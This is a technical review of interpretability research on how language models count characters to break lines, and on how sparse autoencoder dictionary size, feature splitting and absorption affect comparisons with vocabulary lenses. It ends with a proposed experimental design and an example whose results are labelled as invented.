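To find the other character-counting features, the researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then averaged each feature's activation at each character count. The activations of ten features rose and fell smoothly as the count increased, and the features for higher counts were active over wider ranges of counts.

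Gurnee and colleagues could not identify these features just from the texts that activated them. They had seen dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and could tell them apart only by using the rewrapped text. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same representation in four open models and found cases where automatic descriptions of position features were misleading. A search through feature labels, like the one that put SAEs at a disadvantage in the steering comparison, could easily miss a feature for character count.

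### A curve in six dimensions

The ten features are parts of a larger structure. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 separately for each character count from 1 to 150. Six directions contained 95% of the variance among these 150 averages, which formed a helix-like curve in the six-dimensional space.

For most character counts, two of the ten features are active. As the count rises, one fades and the next grows stronger, so their weighted sum moves along the curve. Averages rebuilt from the ten features alone followed the original curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

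A curve can keep 150 character counts clearly apart with vectors of similar length. A linear probe did predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but to keep the counts clearly apart on a straight line, the model would need very long vectors for the highest counts. The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width.

### From the count to the newline

Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the character count with the line width. The current token's query contains the count, and an earlier newline's key contains the width of the line that newline ended.

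A circle shows the principle. Suppose the model represents a count $i$ as $p(i)=(\cos\theta i,\sin\theta i)$ and a width $k$ as $p(k)$ on the same circle. If the head's weights rotate the count forward by $\delta$ characters, the match score is

$$\langle R_\delta\,p(i),\,p(k)\rangle=\cos\big(\theta(i+\delta-k)\big).$$

The score peaks when exactly $\delta$ characters remain, whatever the line width, provided the circle is large enough to hold all the counts without repeating. If the character count and line width were each represented along a single axis, the head could only multiply them, and their product increases with both, so it has no peak at a particular distance from the end of the line.

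The measured weights fit this account. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and they matched best where the two numbers were equal. Applying the boundary head's query and key matrices raised the similarity to almost 1, and each count then matched best with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

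The model needs several boundary heads to tell how many characters remain on the line, because one head's output can be nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. The heads have different offsets, so each distinguishes some distances well, and their sum separates all of them. Two directions contain 92% of the variance in this combined representation.

At about 90% of its depth, the model represents the characters remaining in the line and the length of the next token along nearly perpendicular sets of directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate cases where the token fits from cases where it doesn't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real activations, it distinguished positions that should have a newline from other positions with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

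The crosscoder also has features for this decision. The most influential feature in the aluminum graph is active when the next word would exceed the line width, and it makes the newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Its two strongest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching end of the line.

### Editing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's main directions from one early layer. This substantially increased the model's prediction error only where the next token was a newline. As a control, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

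The control is imperfect because the count directions were chosen for their high variance, so removing them is probably a larger edit than removing random ones. But a general disturbance should also have harmed predictions of ordinary words, so the edit's size alone doesn't explain the result.

They also changed the count to specific values. In the aluminum prompt, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count $c$:

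$$h_{\text{patched}}=h-\mu_{42}+\mu_c .$$

They made this edit at the last token in three adjacent early layers, and gave the token before it a count six lower to keep the two consistent. Editing only the six-dimensional space was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Editing the two-dimensional representation of the characters remaining also changed the newline prediction. These edits are stronger evidence than the ablation because they change the count instead of only damaging it, but they cover only one prompt.

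Gurnee and colleagues also tested changes to the text instead of the activations. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in records of code changes they attend to the marker "@@". The researchers inserted this marker into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length. The heads attended to it, and the insertion disrupted the newline prediction. Of 180 two-character strings they tried, most had only a moderate effect and usually left the newline as the top prediction. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects.

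In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablation in an open model, Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three main count directions at layer 5 sharply increased the line-breaking error at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

Other experiments by Todd and colleagues suggest that these three directions are only part of the mechanism. The original model missed the correct width by an average of 13.5 characters, across widths of up to 300. They fine-tuned it to bring its count activations closer to a perfect helix, without training on its output, and the error fell to 7.3. Copying the improved activations into the original model, but only within the three helix dimensions, reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the improvement must have come from other changes that the training caused.

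### Why a lens might miss the count

The theory of the J-lens suggests that it may have trouble with a representation of the character count, because the count's effect depends on the line width. Changing the count from 32 to 42 should make a newline much more likely in text wrapped at 50 characters, but not in text wrapped at 100. The model compares the count with the line width through attention, and averaging over many texts could remove most of this comparison's effect.

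Second, the direction that increases the count changes along the curve. If the count increases anticlockwise around a circle, for example, a small upward edit would increase it on the right side and decrease it on the left. A lens assigns each direction one fixed set of scores, so it can't represent both effects.

The last step should be much easier to read with a logit lens, because some of the late features directly promote or suppress the newline. A lens applied to every layer might therefore show the decision to break the line but not the character count behind it.

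That would fit the line-width experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where the lens showed no number and swapping number directions did not change the line break. Together, the two studies make line breaking one of the best candidates for causal structure that vocabulary lenses miss.

However, the studies don't form a controlled comparison. The counting study used a crosscoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the lens study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and edited only lens directions in this task. The counting study also predates the J-lens, so it can't show how the lens would read its count features. The count curve is present after only two layers of Haiku, where the J-lens may be too noisy to show it, though the R-lens might do better.

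Similar representations may also support tasks that state a number explicitly. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found the same geometric pattern in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model uses it to estimate how many tokens remain before a target, such as when writing a sentence of an exact length or formatting a table. In some tasks the prompt gives the target length, while in others the model has to infer it. When the prompt gives the length, a lens might show that number even if it doesn't reveal the representation used for the countdown.

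### Features as pieces of a curve

The main interventions on Haiku changed the subspace that contains the curve, not the individual features. The researchers learned what to look for from the features, but once they knew that the model counted characters, they could find the subspace by averaging activations at known counts. The ten features together reconstruct a curve that affects the output, which is indirect evidence that the features are causal.

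Ablating only one of these features could give a misleading result. Suppose two neighbouring features have directions 60° apart, and a count halfway between them has a vector of length 1. Each feature then has an activation of about 0.58. Ablating one leaves a vector of length 0.58 in the other's direction. If the direction gives the model's estimate of the count and the length gives its confidence, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest, the edit produces a less confident estimate of a different count instead of removing the count. The effect on the line break might be small even though the curve as a whole is essential.

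Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that this is a general problem. They trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and examined concepts such as years, temperatures and colours. Ideally, an SAE would need only about three features to represent a curve in three dimensions. Instead, the SAEs spread each concept over many overlapping features, most of which responded to only part of its range. They suggest that steering with a single feature is often unreliable because it pushes activations off the curve. However, their interventions moved activations between the averages for different values, such as Wednesday and Thursday. The output changed smoothly, which suggests that these structures matter but doesn't show how steering a single feature would compare.

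### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested more directly whether staying on a curve matters. They fitted curves through Llama-3.1-8B's average activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages, then moved activations from one value to another, either along the curve or in a straight line.

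Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the values in between, such as Tuesday and Wednesday on the way from Monday to Thursday. The straight path cut across the inside of the curve, and the probability jumped between values that weren't neighbours. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any of the values. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for steering along a curve when the aim is to match a model's output to a chosen distribution. Ordinary steering also follows a straight line, whether the direction comes from an SAE or a lens.

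But a smooth curve through a set of averages doesn't prove that the model uses every point on it. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the weekday curve in the same model. When they moved activations around the curve at layer 2, the output changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between. The changes were smoother at layer 28, which is close to the output and is where Wurgaft and colleagues had made their edits.

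Another experiment tested whether the space between two weekdays represents the time of day. Moving an activation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. An edit of the same size along the difference between late and early times, a direction outside the curve, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The weekdays therefore behave more like seven separate states than a continuous scale, and a separate feature for each day might be a reasonable unit for intervention.

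Character counts are less likely to form such distinct states. Neighbouring count features overlap, and probes for the count in Haiku have a typical error of about five characters, so the model doesn't seem to clearly separate 41 from 42. Repeating the layer-2 test on the count curve would show whether the output changes gradually along the curve or in steps that match the features.

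## How dictionary size and sparsity change the comparison

The ten count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a dictionary of ten million features. A smaller dictionary might have covered the same curve with three broad features, and a larger dictionary with thirty narrow ones. Researchers who ablated the features one at a time could then have reached different conclusions about the same model. A comparison between features and lens directions therefore depends partly on the dictionary's size and on how many of its features are active at once.

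### Missing features and reconstruction error

A dictionary that is too small may have no feature for the variable that matters. It can also merge features that tend to occur together, because this lowers its reconstruction error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls this hedging. If one feature combined a loop variable with the code's indentation, ablating it might have a large effect without showing which of the two was responsible.

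In 2024, researchers tried to solve this by training much larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million features, though only 12 million of them remained in use. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4 and kept all but 7% in use. They also fitted a formula for how the reconstruction error depends on the number of features $n$ and the number active at once. With 32 active features, it reduces to

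$$E(n)\approx 0.20+1.49\,n^{-0.163},$$

where an error of 1 means doing no better than always predicting the average activation. The formula gives 0.51 for 16,384 features and 0.36 for 1,048,576. Having 64 times as many features thus removes less than a third of the error, and the 0.20 remains however large the dictionary is.

The part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct affects the model's behaviour. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest autoencoder, GPT-4's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

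It's less clear whether the part missing from the reconstruction is unusually important. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction disturbed the output far more than a random change of the same length. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) used a more realistic comparison, the difference between two random activations with the same covariance as real ones. By this measure, the reconstruction error affected the output about as much as ordinary variation of the same size, although the results varied between layers.

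Ablating or steering SAE features can't test what the reconstruction leaves out. A lens doesn't have this gap because it is applied to the whole activation. If a lens swap works but no SAE feature has the same effect, the concept may lie in the reconstruction error. That would be a failure of the dictionary and wouldn't show that learned features in general are worse than lens directions.

### Splitting

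A larger dictionary can also split a single feature from a smaller one into several. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with separate features for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". They don't consider this a problem in itself, since both features are easy to identify.

Splitting a feature does change the measured effects, and the change depends on whether the new features are active at different positions or together. Suppose a punctuation feature is active at 10% of token positions, and ablating it lowers a logit by 1 at each of them. A larger dictionary might have a separate feature for each of five equally common punctuation marks. Ablating one of these would still lower the logit by 1 where it was active, but it would be active at only 2% of positions, so its average effect over all text would fall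 from 0.1 to 0.02. Alternatively, five features might be active together and each contribute a fifth of the effect. Ablating one would then lower the logit by only about 0.2, even where it was active. The overlapping count features are closer to this second case.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses the example of punctuation, where the model's behaviour may depend on the general category. A dictionary with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks may have no feature for that category. Researchers would then have to ablate all of the separate features together to see the category's effect.

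Feature splitting seems to account for much of the growth in large dictionaries. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tested transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a block's output from its input. As dictionary size increased from 4,000 to 32,000 entries, the number of features active at least once per million tokens grew roughly in proportion. A further check indicated that the transcoders were splitting features rather than finding new ones. A method that breaks down the model's weights instead of its activations used 6,500 to 7,000 components, however many were available.

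The share of features that a lens can read depends on the dictionary as well as the model. Suppose 15 of 100 features are readable. If a larger dictionary splits each readable feature in two and each unreadable one in four, 30 of its 370 features are readable. The share falls from 15% to 8%, although the model has not changed. A large number of unreadable features is thus weak evidence that a lens misses many separate causes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no study showing that the parts of a split feature have distinct causal roles.

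### Absorption

In absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One feature is active on most tokens that start with "s", but not on "short", where a feature for variants of that word is active instead.

The researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated each active feature. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. This feature's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general feature's. But it is about five times as active on this word as the general feature is on other words, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe direction. When they removed the probe direction from the "short" feature before ablating it,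 the effect disappeared.

The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for the rest of the meaning of "short", both of unit length and at right angles. The activation for "short" contains $p+c$. Two features can reconstruct it with activations of 1 each, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature with direction $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ can reconstruct it equally well with an activation of $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Limiting the number of active features in an SAE has a similar effect, because the merged feature counts as one active feature instead of two.

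In a toy model with four known features, Chanin and colleagues found that the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE absorbed the more general one. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), absorption is a form of splitting in which the general feature comes to mean "none of the more specific cases". The resulting features never occur together, which makes them a stable solution to the training objective. On this account, longer training wouldn't remove the problem.

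Chanin and colleagues found higher absorption rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports the highest average rates as about 0.35. The method probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already moved the letter to a later position.

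Absorption can distort a comparison with a lens in both directions. If researchers ablate the general "starts with S" feature on "short", nothing happens, and they may wrongly conclude that the SAE doesn't represent the first letter. If they ablate the "short" feature, the model's spelling changes, although the feature's top lens tokens may only be forms of "short". The change comes from a component of the feature along a direction that the lens might read as "S", but it could look like an effect that the lens misses.

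*HiPACE* (2026) examines families of concepts such as fruit, apple, banana and pear. The directions for the general and specific concepts had comparable causal effects, so the effect came from the space they share, not from a single "fruit" feature. This is another reason to intervene on a group of related features before concluding that a dictionary fails to capture a cause.

### SAEBench and Matryoshka SAEs

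*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. Larger dictionaries generally preserved the model's predictions better, and their features were easier to describe. But absorption got worse with size in almost every type of SAE. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, where it got only slightly worse. Its smaller inner dictionaries have to reconstruct the activation on their own, so training favors keeping general features as the full dictionary grows.

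Matryoshka SAEs also improved with dictionary size on spurious correlation removal, while most other types became worse. In this test, researchers train a classifier on activations in which two attributes coincide, such as profession and gender. They then ablate the features most associated with gender and measure how much better the classifier identifies professions. The decline in the other types persisted when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of ablated features, which suggests that it didn't occur only because a fixed number is a smaller share of a larger dictionary.

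This result deserves little weight here for two reasons. First, the test measures a separate classifier and never runs the language model's later layers, so it doesn't show an effect on behaviour. Second, the scores are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that scores fell during training for two of four SAEs when the test ablated ten features. If the scores were reliable, this would mean that training made those SAEs worse. The decline was more widespread when the test ablated 500 features.

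Chanin's audit didn't cover the absorption measure, so it gives no reason to doubt that absorption grows with dictionary size. But Karvonen and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same amount of data, and the larger ones may have needed more data.

No single level of sparsity was best either. A higher L0 reduced absorption but often made features harder to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise.

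### Dictionary sweeps with interventions

Newer studies vary the dictionary and measure the effect on the model's output. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) fine-tuned four models on facts about fictional authors, then suppressed the features that were more active for one author than for the others. Their selectivity score divides the increase in loss on that author by the increase on the others, so a score of 1 means the edit raised loss equally on both.

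| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

With the smallest dictionary, GPT-2 Large's features seemed useless for this purpose, but with the largest, the model had one of the highest scores. In GPT-2 Small, larger dictionaries gave slightly worse results.

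Better reconstruction may explain part of the improvement. Hatua and colleagues ran the later layers on the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error contributed to the increase in loss on both the chosen author and the others. Suppose suppressing the features raises the loss by 0.6 on the chosen author and 0.1 on the others, a selectivity of 6. If reconstruction error adds 0.5 to both, selectivity drops to 1.1/0.6, about 1.8. A dictionary with less error would have higher selectivity even if its features were no more specific.

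Hatua and colleagues attribute the improvement to better separation between authors. In GPT-2 Large, they took the 2,048 features that most favoured the chosen author and measured the overlap between those active for that author and those active for the others. This overlap fell from 0.90 in the smallest dictionary to 0.47 in the largest. But 2,048 features are half of the smallest dictionary and 3% of the largest. Across all features in use, the overlap fell only from 0.90 to 0.80.

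Results can also vary between dictionaries of the same size. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* used features to repair an error in the telescope model described earlier. The model greatly underestimates a galaxy's brightness when a map of detected objects puts the galaxy in the wrong place. The researcher steered the model with features that were more active when the map was correct, kept the edits equal in length, and measured how much of the lost brightness they restored.

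| Dictionary size | 16 active features | 32 active features | 64 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 38.7% | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| 8,192 | 37.4% | 31.5% | 53.5% |
| 32,768 | 74.7% | 54.2% | 36.4% |

Allowing more active features improved results in the smallest dictionary and worsened them in the largest. Only two of the 15 dictionaries did better than a simple difference between average activations, which recovered 64.3%. A random direction recovered 13.4%.

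Some of the variation was due to chance. For each size, the researcher trained three dictionaries with 32 active features that differed only in their random seed. Recovery ranged from 45.5% to 63.9% for the smallest size and from 52.2% to 69.7% for the largest. The best dictionary in the table was trained with only one seed, so it might not beat the simple difference if retrained with another. Neither the model nor the task involves language, but a comparison between a lens and a single SAE could also depend on the seed.

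In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) used statistics computed before steering to try to predict how consistent a feature's effects would be and how much steering with it would disturb other features. One of these statistics was the size of the feature's direct effect on the logits, which is what the logit lens measures. In Llama-3.1-8B, Duan changed the dictionary but kept the layers, texts and steering strength the same.

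The predictions beat one based only on how often a feature was active, by 0.45 in average rank correlation with 32,000 features and by 0.42 with 128,000. When Duan used them to choose features for new texts, however, the features chosen from the smaller dictionary caused fewer side effects but were no more consistent. In the larger dictionary, choosing by direct logit effects gave more consistent features but did not reduce side effects. A lens-based statistic can thus be useful for different purposes in two dictionaries for the same model.

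### Sparsity and sensitive directions

An SAE with fewer active features has to put more of the activation into each one. If $k$ features at right angles to each other contribute equally to a reconstruction of length 1, each contributes a vector of length $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.25 for 16 features and 0.125 for 64. Ablating one feature is therefore a larger edit in the sparser SAE, and it may have a larger effect for that reason alone.

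Lee and Heimersheim avoided this problem by using edits of equal length. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, they chose features that were inactive in a text and moved the activations along their decoder directions. They increased the edit length from 0 to 101 (the average distance between two activations is about 82) and measured the KL divergence over about two million tokens.

Features from SAEs with a lower L0 changed the output more, in standard SAEs and in both end-to-end variants. All features had a larger effect than directions chosen uniformly at random, but whether they had a larger effect than the more realistic random directions depended on the type of SAE and its L0. So a researcher could make SAE features look stronger or weaker than the latter by choosing a different SAE for the same layer.

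This doesn't show that sparser SAEs find more of the model's own variables. In a longer post about the experiments, written under his first name, Daniel (2024) suggests that the features of sparser SAEs may lie closer to the directions in which activations vary most. He also reports generally the same pattern for features that were active in the text.

The end-to-end SAEs did no better than standard ones, although their training takes the model's output into account. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 30, features from the basic end-to-end version had the smallest effect. The version that also matches later activations came closer to the standard SAE, especially for longer edits. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end features point more evenly in all directions, including ones that activations rarely use.

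The comparison may have been unfair to the end-to-end SAEs because it matched them with standard SAEs on L0. At the same L0, end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance, so matching on performance would have given them a lower L0, which was associated with stronger effects. The test also measured how far the output moved, not whether it moved in a useful direction. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that end-to-end training produces stronger features, but it isn't evidence that such training can't find causes a lens misses.

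### The best of many features

A large dictionary also gives researchers more chances to find an impressive feature by luck. Suppose that none of its $N$ features has any effect, but that measurement noise gives each one an independent score from a standard normal distribution. The chance that one score exceeds a large value $x$ is roughly $e^{-x^2/2}$, so about $Ne^{-x^2/2}$ features should exceed it. Setting this number to 1 gives the approximate size of the highest score:

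$$x_{\max}\approx\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

If feature scores are independent standard normal noise, the largest of n scores is roughly √(2 ln n), which is about 4.4 for 16,384 features and 5.3 for 1,048,576. The formula is slightly too high, as the average maximum is closer to 4.0 and 4.9, but the gap between the two dictionary sizes is still 0.9. A score of 4 would be remarkable for a feature chosen in advance, but it is what we would expect from noise for the best feature in the smaller dictionary.

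If the standard error of an ablation effect is 0.02 logits, the strongest of 16,384 features with no real effect will seem to have an effect of about 0.09 logits, and the strongest of a million about 0.11. Both are larger than the average effect of 0.063 that Cho and colleagues measured for features tied to content nouns.

Real features aren't independent. A split feature may have many near-copies whose scores rise and fall together, so the maximum grows more slowly than the formula predicts. Features that never become active shouldn't count, but excluding them changes the result little. For the dictionary with 34 million features, the formula gives 5.9 for all of them and 5.7 for the 12 million in use.

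Gao and colleagues used a measure that is open to this problem. For each of 61 classification tasks, they recorded the score of the single best feature, and larger dictionaries generally scored better. The improvement may be real, because a larger dictionary can contain a better feature. But adding only noisy features would also tend to raise the best score.

Retesting the chosen feature on new data removes any advantage it gained by luck. A useless feature that scored 5.3 in the search has an expected score of zero in the retest, however large the dictionary was.

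If a search for features measures the wrong thing, repeating the measurement on new data doesn't fix the problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* reports that regression slopes still greatly overstated the effects of steering when they were re-estimated on new prompts, and that 21% to 50% of them had the wrong sign, depending on the model.

### Matching a dictionary to a lens

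A vocabulary lens has one direction per token at each layer, and researchers can't make it larger without adding tokens. To compare it fairly with an SAE, they can match the number of candidates, the number of active directions or the size of the edit, but each choice leaves some other difference between the two methods.

If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and an SAE has a million features, researchers could compare equal numbers of candidates by sampling a tenth of the SAE features. But if the SAE had split a concept into ten features, the sample would contain only one of them on average. A smaller SAE would avoid this problem but might merge the concept with others. The 100,000 lens directions also represent fewer than 100,000 concepts, since they include several forms of the same word and fragments such as "phot".

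Labels also make the comparison uneven. A researcher who wants to edit "spider" can use the lens direction for that token, but may have to search the whole SAE dictionary for the matching feature. That search favours the SAE, because one of the many candidates may score well by chance, unless the researcher chooses the feature on prompts that aren't used in the test. If the researcher relies on inaccurate labels, the search would instead favour the lens, because it could pick the wrong feature.

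*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides a natural limit of about 25 active J-lens directions. Researchers could keep the 25 strongest SAE features at each position and compare them with the 25 J-lens directions that best fit the activation. However, the SAE features would usually account for much more of the activation. If they covered 60% of its squared length and the lens directions covered 6%, removing the SAE features would be an edit about 3.2 times as long as removing the lens directions.

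Researchers could correct this by shortening the SAE edit to the length of the lens edit. In the example, that would mean reducing the features' activations by about 32% instead of removing them. If a later neuron responds only when its input exceeds a threshold, the smaller reduction might not change the neuron's output, even though removing the features would change it. Lengthening the lens edit instead could push activations outside their normal range.

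Edits of equal length can also differ in how much they disturb the model. In Lee and Heimersheim's experiments, random directions that matched the covariance of real activations changed the output more than uniformly random ones of the same length. A comparison at equal length therefore needs random controls that resemble each kind of direction.

Another option is to adjust each edit until it produces the same KL divergence, as Lee, Bang and colleagues did when they tested Query Lens. This allows a fair comparison of which tokens or behaviours the features and lens directions change. It can't show which has the stronger effect, because the adjustment makes the total effects equal.

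## Designing a test against intervention effects

None of the experiments described so far swaps SAE features and lens directions on matched automatic and reported tasks, but researchers have already published most of the parts such a comparison needs. A test combining them would have to show that changing a feature changes the model's behaviour, that the effect doesn't pass through anything the lens can decode into words, and that the lens scores would not have predicted the effect.

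### Tasks and prompts

The test starts from the paired design in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which uses the same piece of information in a reported task and an automatic task. For a Spanish passage, the model could be asked to name the language (reported) and to continue the text (automatic).

Researchers should sort the tasks into reported and automatic before they look at any lens readings, because sorting them by the results would make the conclusion circular. They could use a written rule that classifies a task as reported if the instructions require the model to name the variable, and as automatic if the model can answer without naming it or reasoning about it. Two people could apply the rule independently and drop any task on which they disagree. The researchers would separately analyze tasks that fit neither category, such as naming a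 famous author who wrote in the language.

Three changes would address gaps in the published experiments. First, both tasks should depend on a single next token, so that the edit is equally close to the answer in both. In the continuation task, the experimenter could stop the passage where the next word should be "but" and check whether the model prefers Spanish "pero" or French "mais". Second, the edit should cover the passage as well as the question. Third, if a lens direction is inactive during the automatic task, as in line breaking, the experimenter should add it at the strength it has during the reported task.

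### Selecting and matching directions

The experimenter should choose features and lens directions on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another, as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* does. That study also groups prompts by task, answer and length in tokens, so that a comparison within a group doesn't merely reflect a change of answer. Holding out whole passages would be best here, since two questions about the same passage share most of their tokens.

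The test should give both methods the same chance to find a good direction. If researchers search a million features for those with the largest predicted effect on continuations, they should search the lens's whole vocabulary by the same criterion and also test the obvious choice, "Spanish". They should exclude the words that count as answers, because a lens direction for "mais" might change the continuation simply by promoting that word.

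The swap formula for lens directions, $\Delta h=V(\sigma(c)-c)$, can also be used with an SAE if $V$ contains the decoder directions of a "Spanish" feature and a "French" feature. This edit adds no reconstruction error and works even if the encoder fails to activate a feature. A second version should exchange the two features' activations instead, because an effect that appears only with the decoder directions is due to those directions, not to the features as the SAE uses them.

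The relative edit size that Bhalla and colleagues used puts both methods on a common scale. The edits should also cover the same token positions and layers. Published lens swaps often cover a band of layers, while an SAE usually covers only one, so researchers would need to use an SAE for each layer in the band or restrict both methods to a single layer. As a control, they should swap random pairs of features that come from the same dictionary and are active about as often and as strongly as the chosen features.

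### Splitting and clamping

The next step is to find out whether the feature works through its lens-readable part. Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors this way and note that the same method applies to SAE feature directions. If the matrix $P$ contains the J-space parts of the two decoder directions and $R$ contains what remains, then $V=P+R$ and

$$\Delta h=P\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)+R\big(\sigma(c)-c\big).$$

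The experimenter can apply each term as a separate edit. The two edits add up to the original edit, so this avoids the rescaling that complicated the published comparison of the two parts. Their effects may still not add up to the original effect, because later layers can respond nonlinearly.

If the remainder changes the continuation, it might do so only after later layers turn it into a form the lens can read. Clamping lens directions blocks this route, but the experimenter can't clamp all of them because J-lens directions typically span the whole residual stream. Holding them all fixed would hold the entire activation fixed and block every effect.

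The list of clamped directions therefore has to be limited, and the researchers should write it down before the final measurements. For the language experiment, it could include the names of both languages, their translations, related words such as "Paris", and any other tokens that rise in the lens when the researchers apply the remainder to the selection prompts. It should leave out the words that count as answers, since clamping "mais" in the last layer could prevent the model from writing it, regardless of how the model chose it.

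Three checks would show whether the clamp works as intended:

- Without any other edit, the clamp should change nothing, because each coordinate already has the value at which the clamp holds it.
- If a lens swap changes "Hola" to "Bonjour", clamping the language names in the layers after the swap should restore "Hola".
- Clamping the same number of unrelated lens directions should leave the remainder's effect mostly intact. If it doesn't, the clamp may be blocking effects simply by holding part of the activation still.

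### The prediction test

Even if the remainder works under the clamp, its many weak lens scores could add up to a correct forecast of its effect. For edit $i$ in context $c$, let $y_{ic}$ be the measured change in the logit of "mais" minus that of "pero". The lens's forecast is

$$\ell_{ic}=(w_{\text{mais}}-w_{\text{pero}})^\top J_\ell\,\Delta h_{ic},$$

where $w$ stands for the corresponding row of the unembedding. On the selection prompts, researchers would fit two regressions:

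$$y_{ic}=a+b\,\ell_{ic}+e_{ic},\qquad y_{ic}=a+b\,\ell_{ic}+\theta^\top z_{ic}+e_{ic}.$$

The vector $z_{ic}$ contains information from the SAE, such as which feature the experimenter edited and which other features were active. The coefficient $b$ corrects the overall scale of the lens's forecast, so the lens isn't penalized merely for predicting effects that are all, say, half the right size. The test compares the two regressions' errors on held-out prompts.

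The choice of $z$ matters, as the three-axis example shows. Suppose researchers make equal numbers of unit edits to axis 3, whose effect on A is always 2, and to axis 2, whose effect is +3 or −3 equally often. The J-lens's predictions, 2 and 0, explain 18% of the variance in the effects. Adding the identity of the edited axis explains no more, because the J-lens already predicts axis 2's average effect of zero correctly. If another feature indicates which kind of context the model is in, adding its product with the edit to axis 2 raises the explained variance to 100%.

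If the lens also shows the kind of context, perhaps through the words "correct" and "wrong", the first regression should include those readings. Otherwise, an improvement could come from information about the context that both methods provide. A further control should replace the features with the same number of random directions from the same dictionary.

The gradient on each prompt gives an upper reference point for how well a linear method can predict the effects of small edits. If the gradient predicts the effects well but neither regression does, the features have not supplied the missing information. If the gradient also fails, the edits are probably too large for any linear prediction.

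### An invented example

Suppose that researchers run the test on 200 passages and get the results below. All of the numbers are invented.

| Edit | Reported answers flipped | Automatic answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Swap of lens directions | 80% | 5% |
| Swap of SAE features | 70% | 35% |
| Remainder of the features, with lens coordinates clamped | Not run | 32% |
| Swap of random dictionary directions | Not run | 4% |

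The features flip 30 points more of the automatic answers than the lens directions do, and 10 points fewer of the reported ones. The interaction is the difference between these differences:

$$(35-5)-(70-80)=40\ \text{points}.$$

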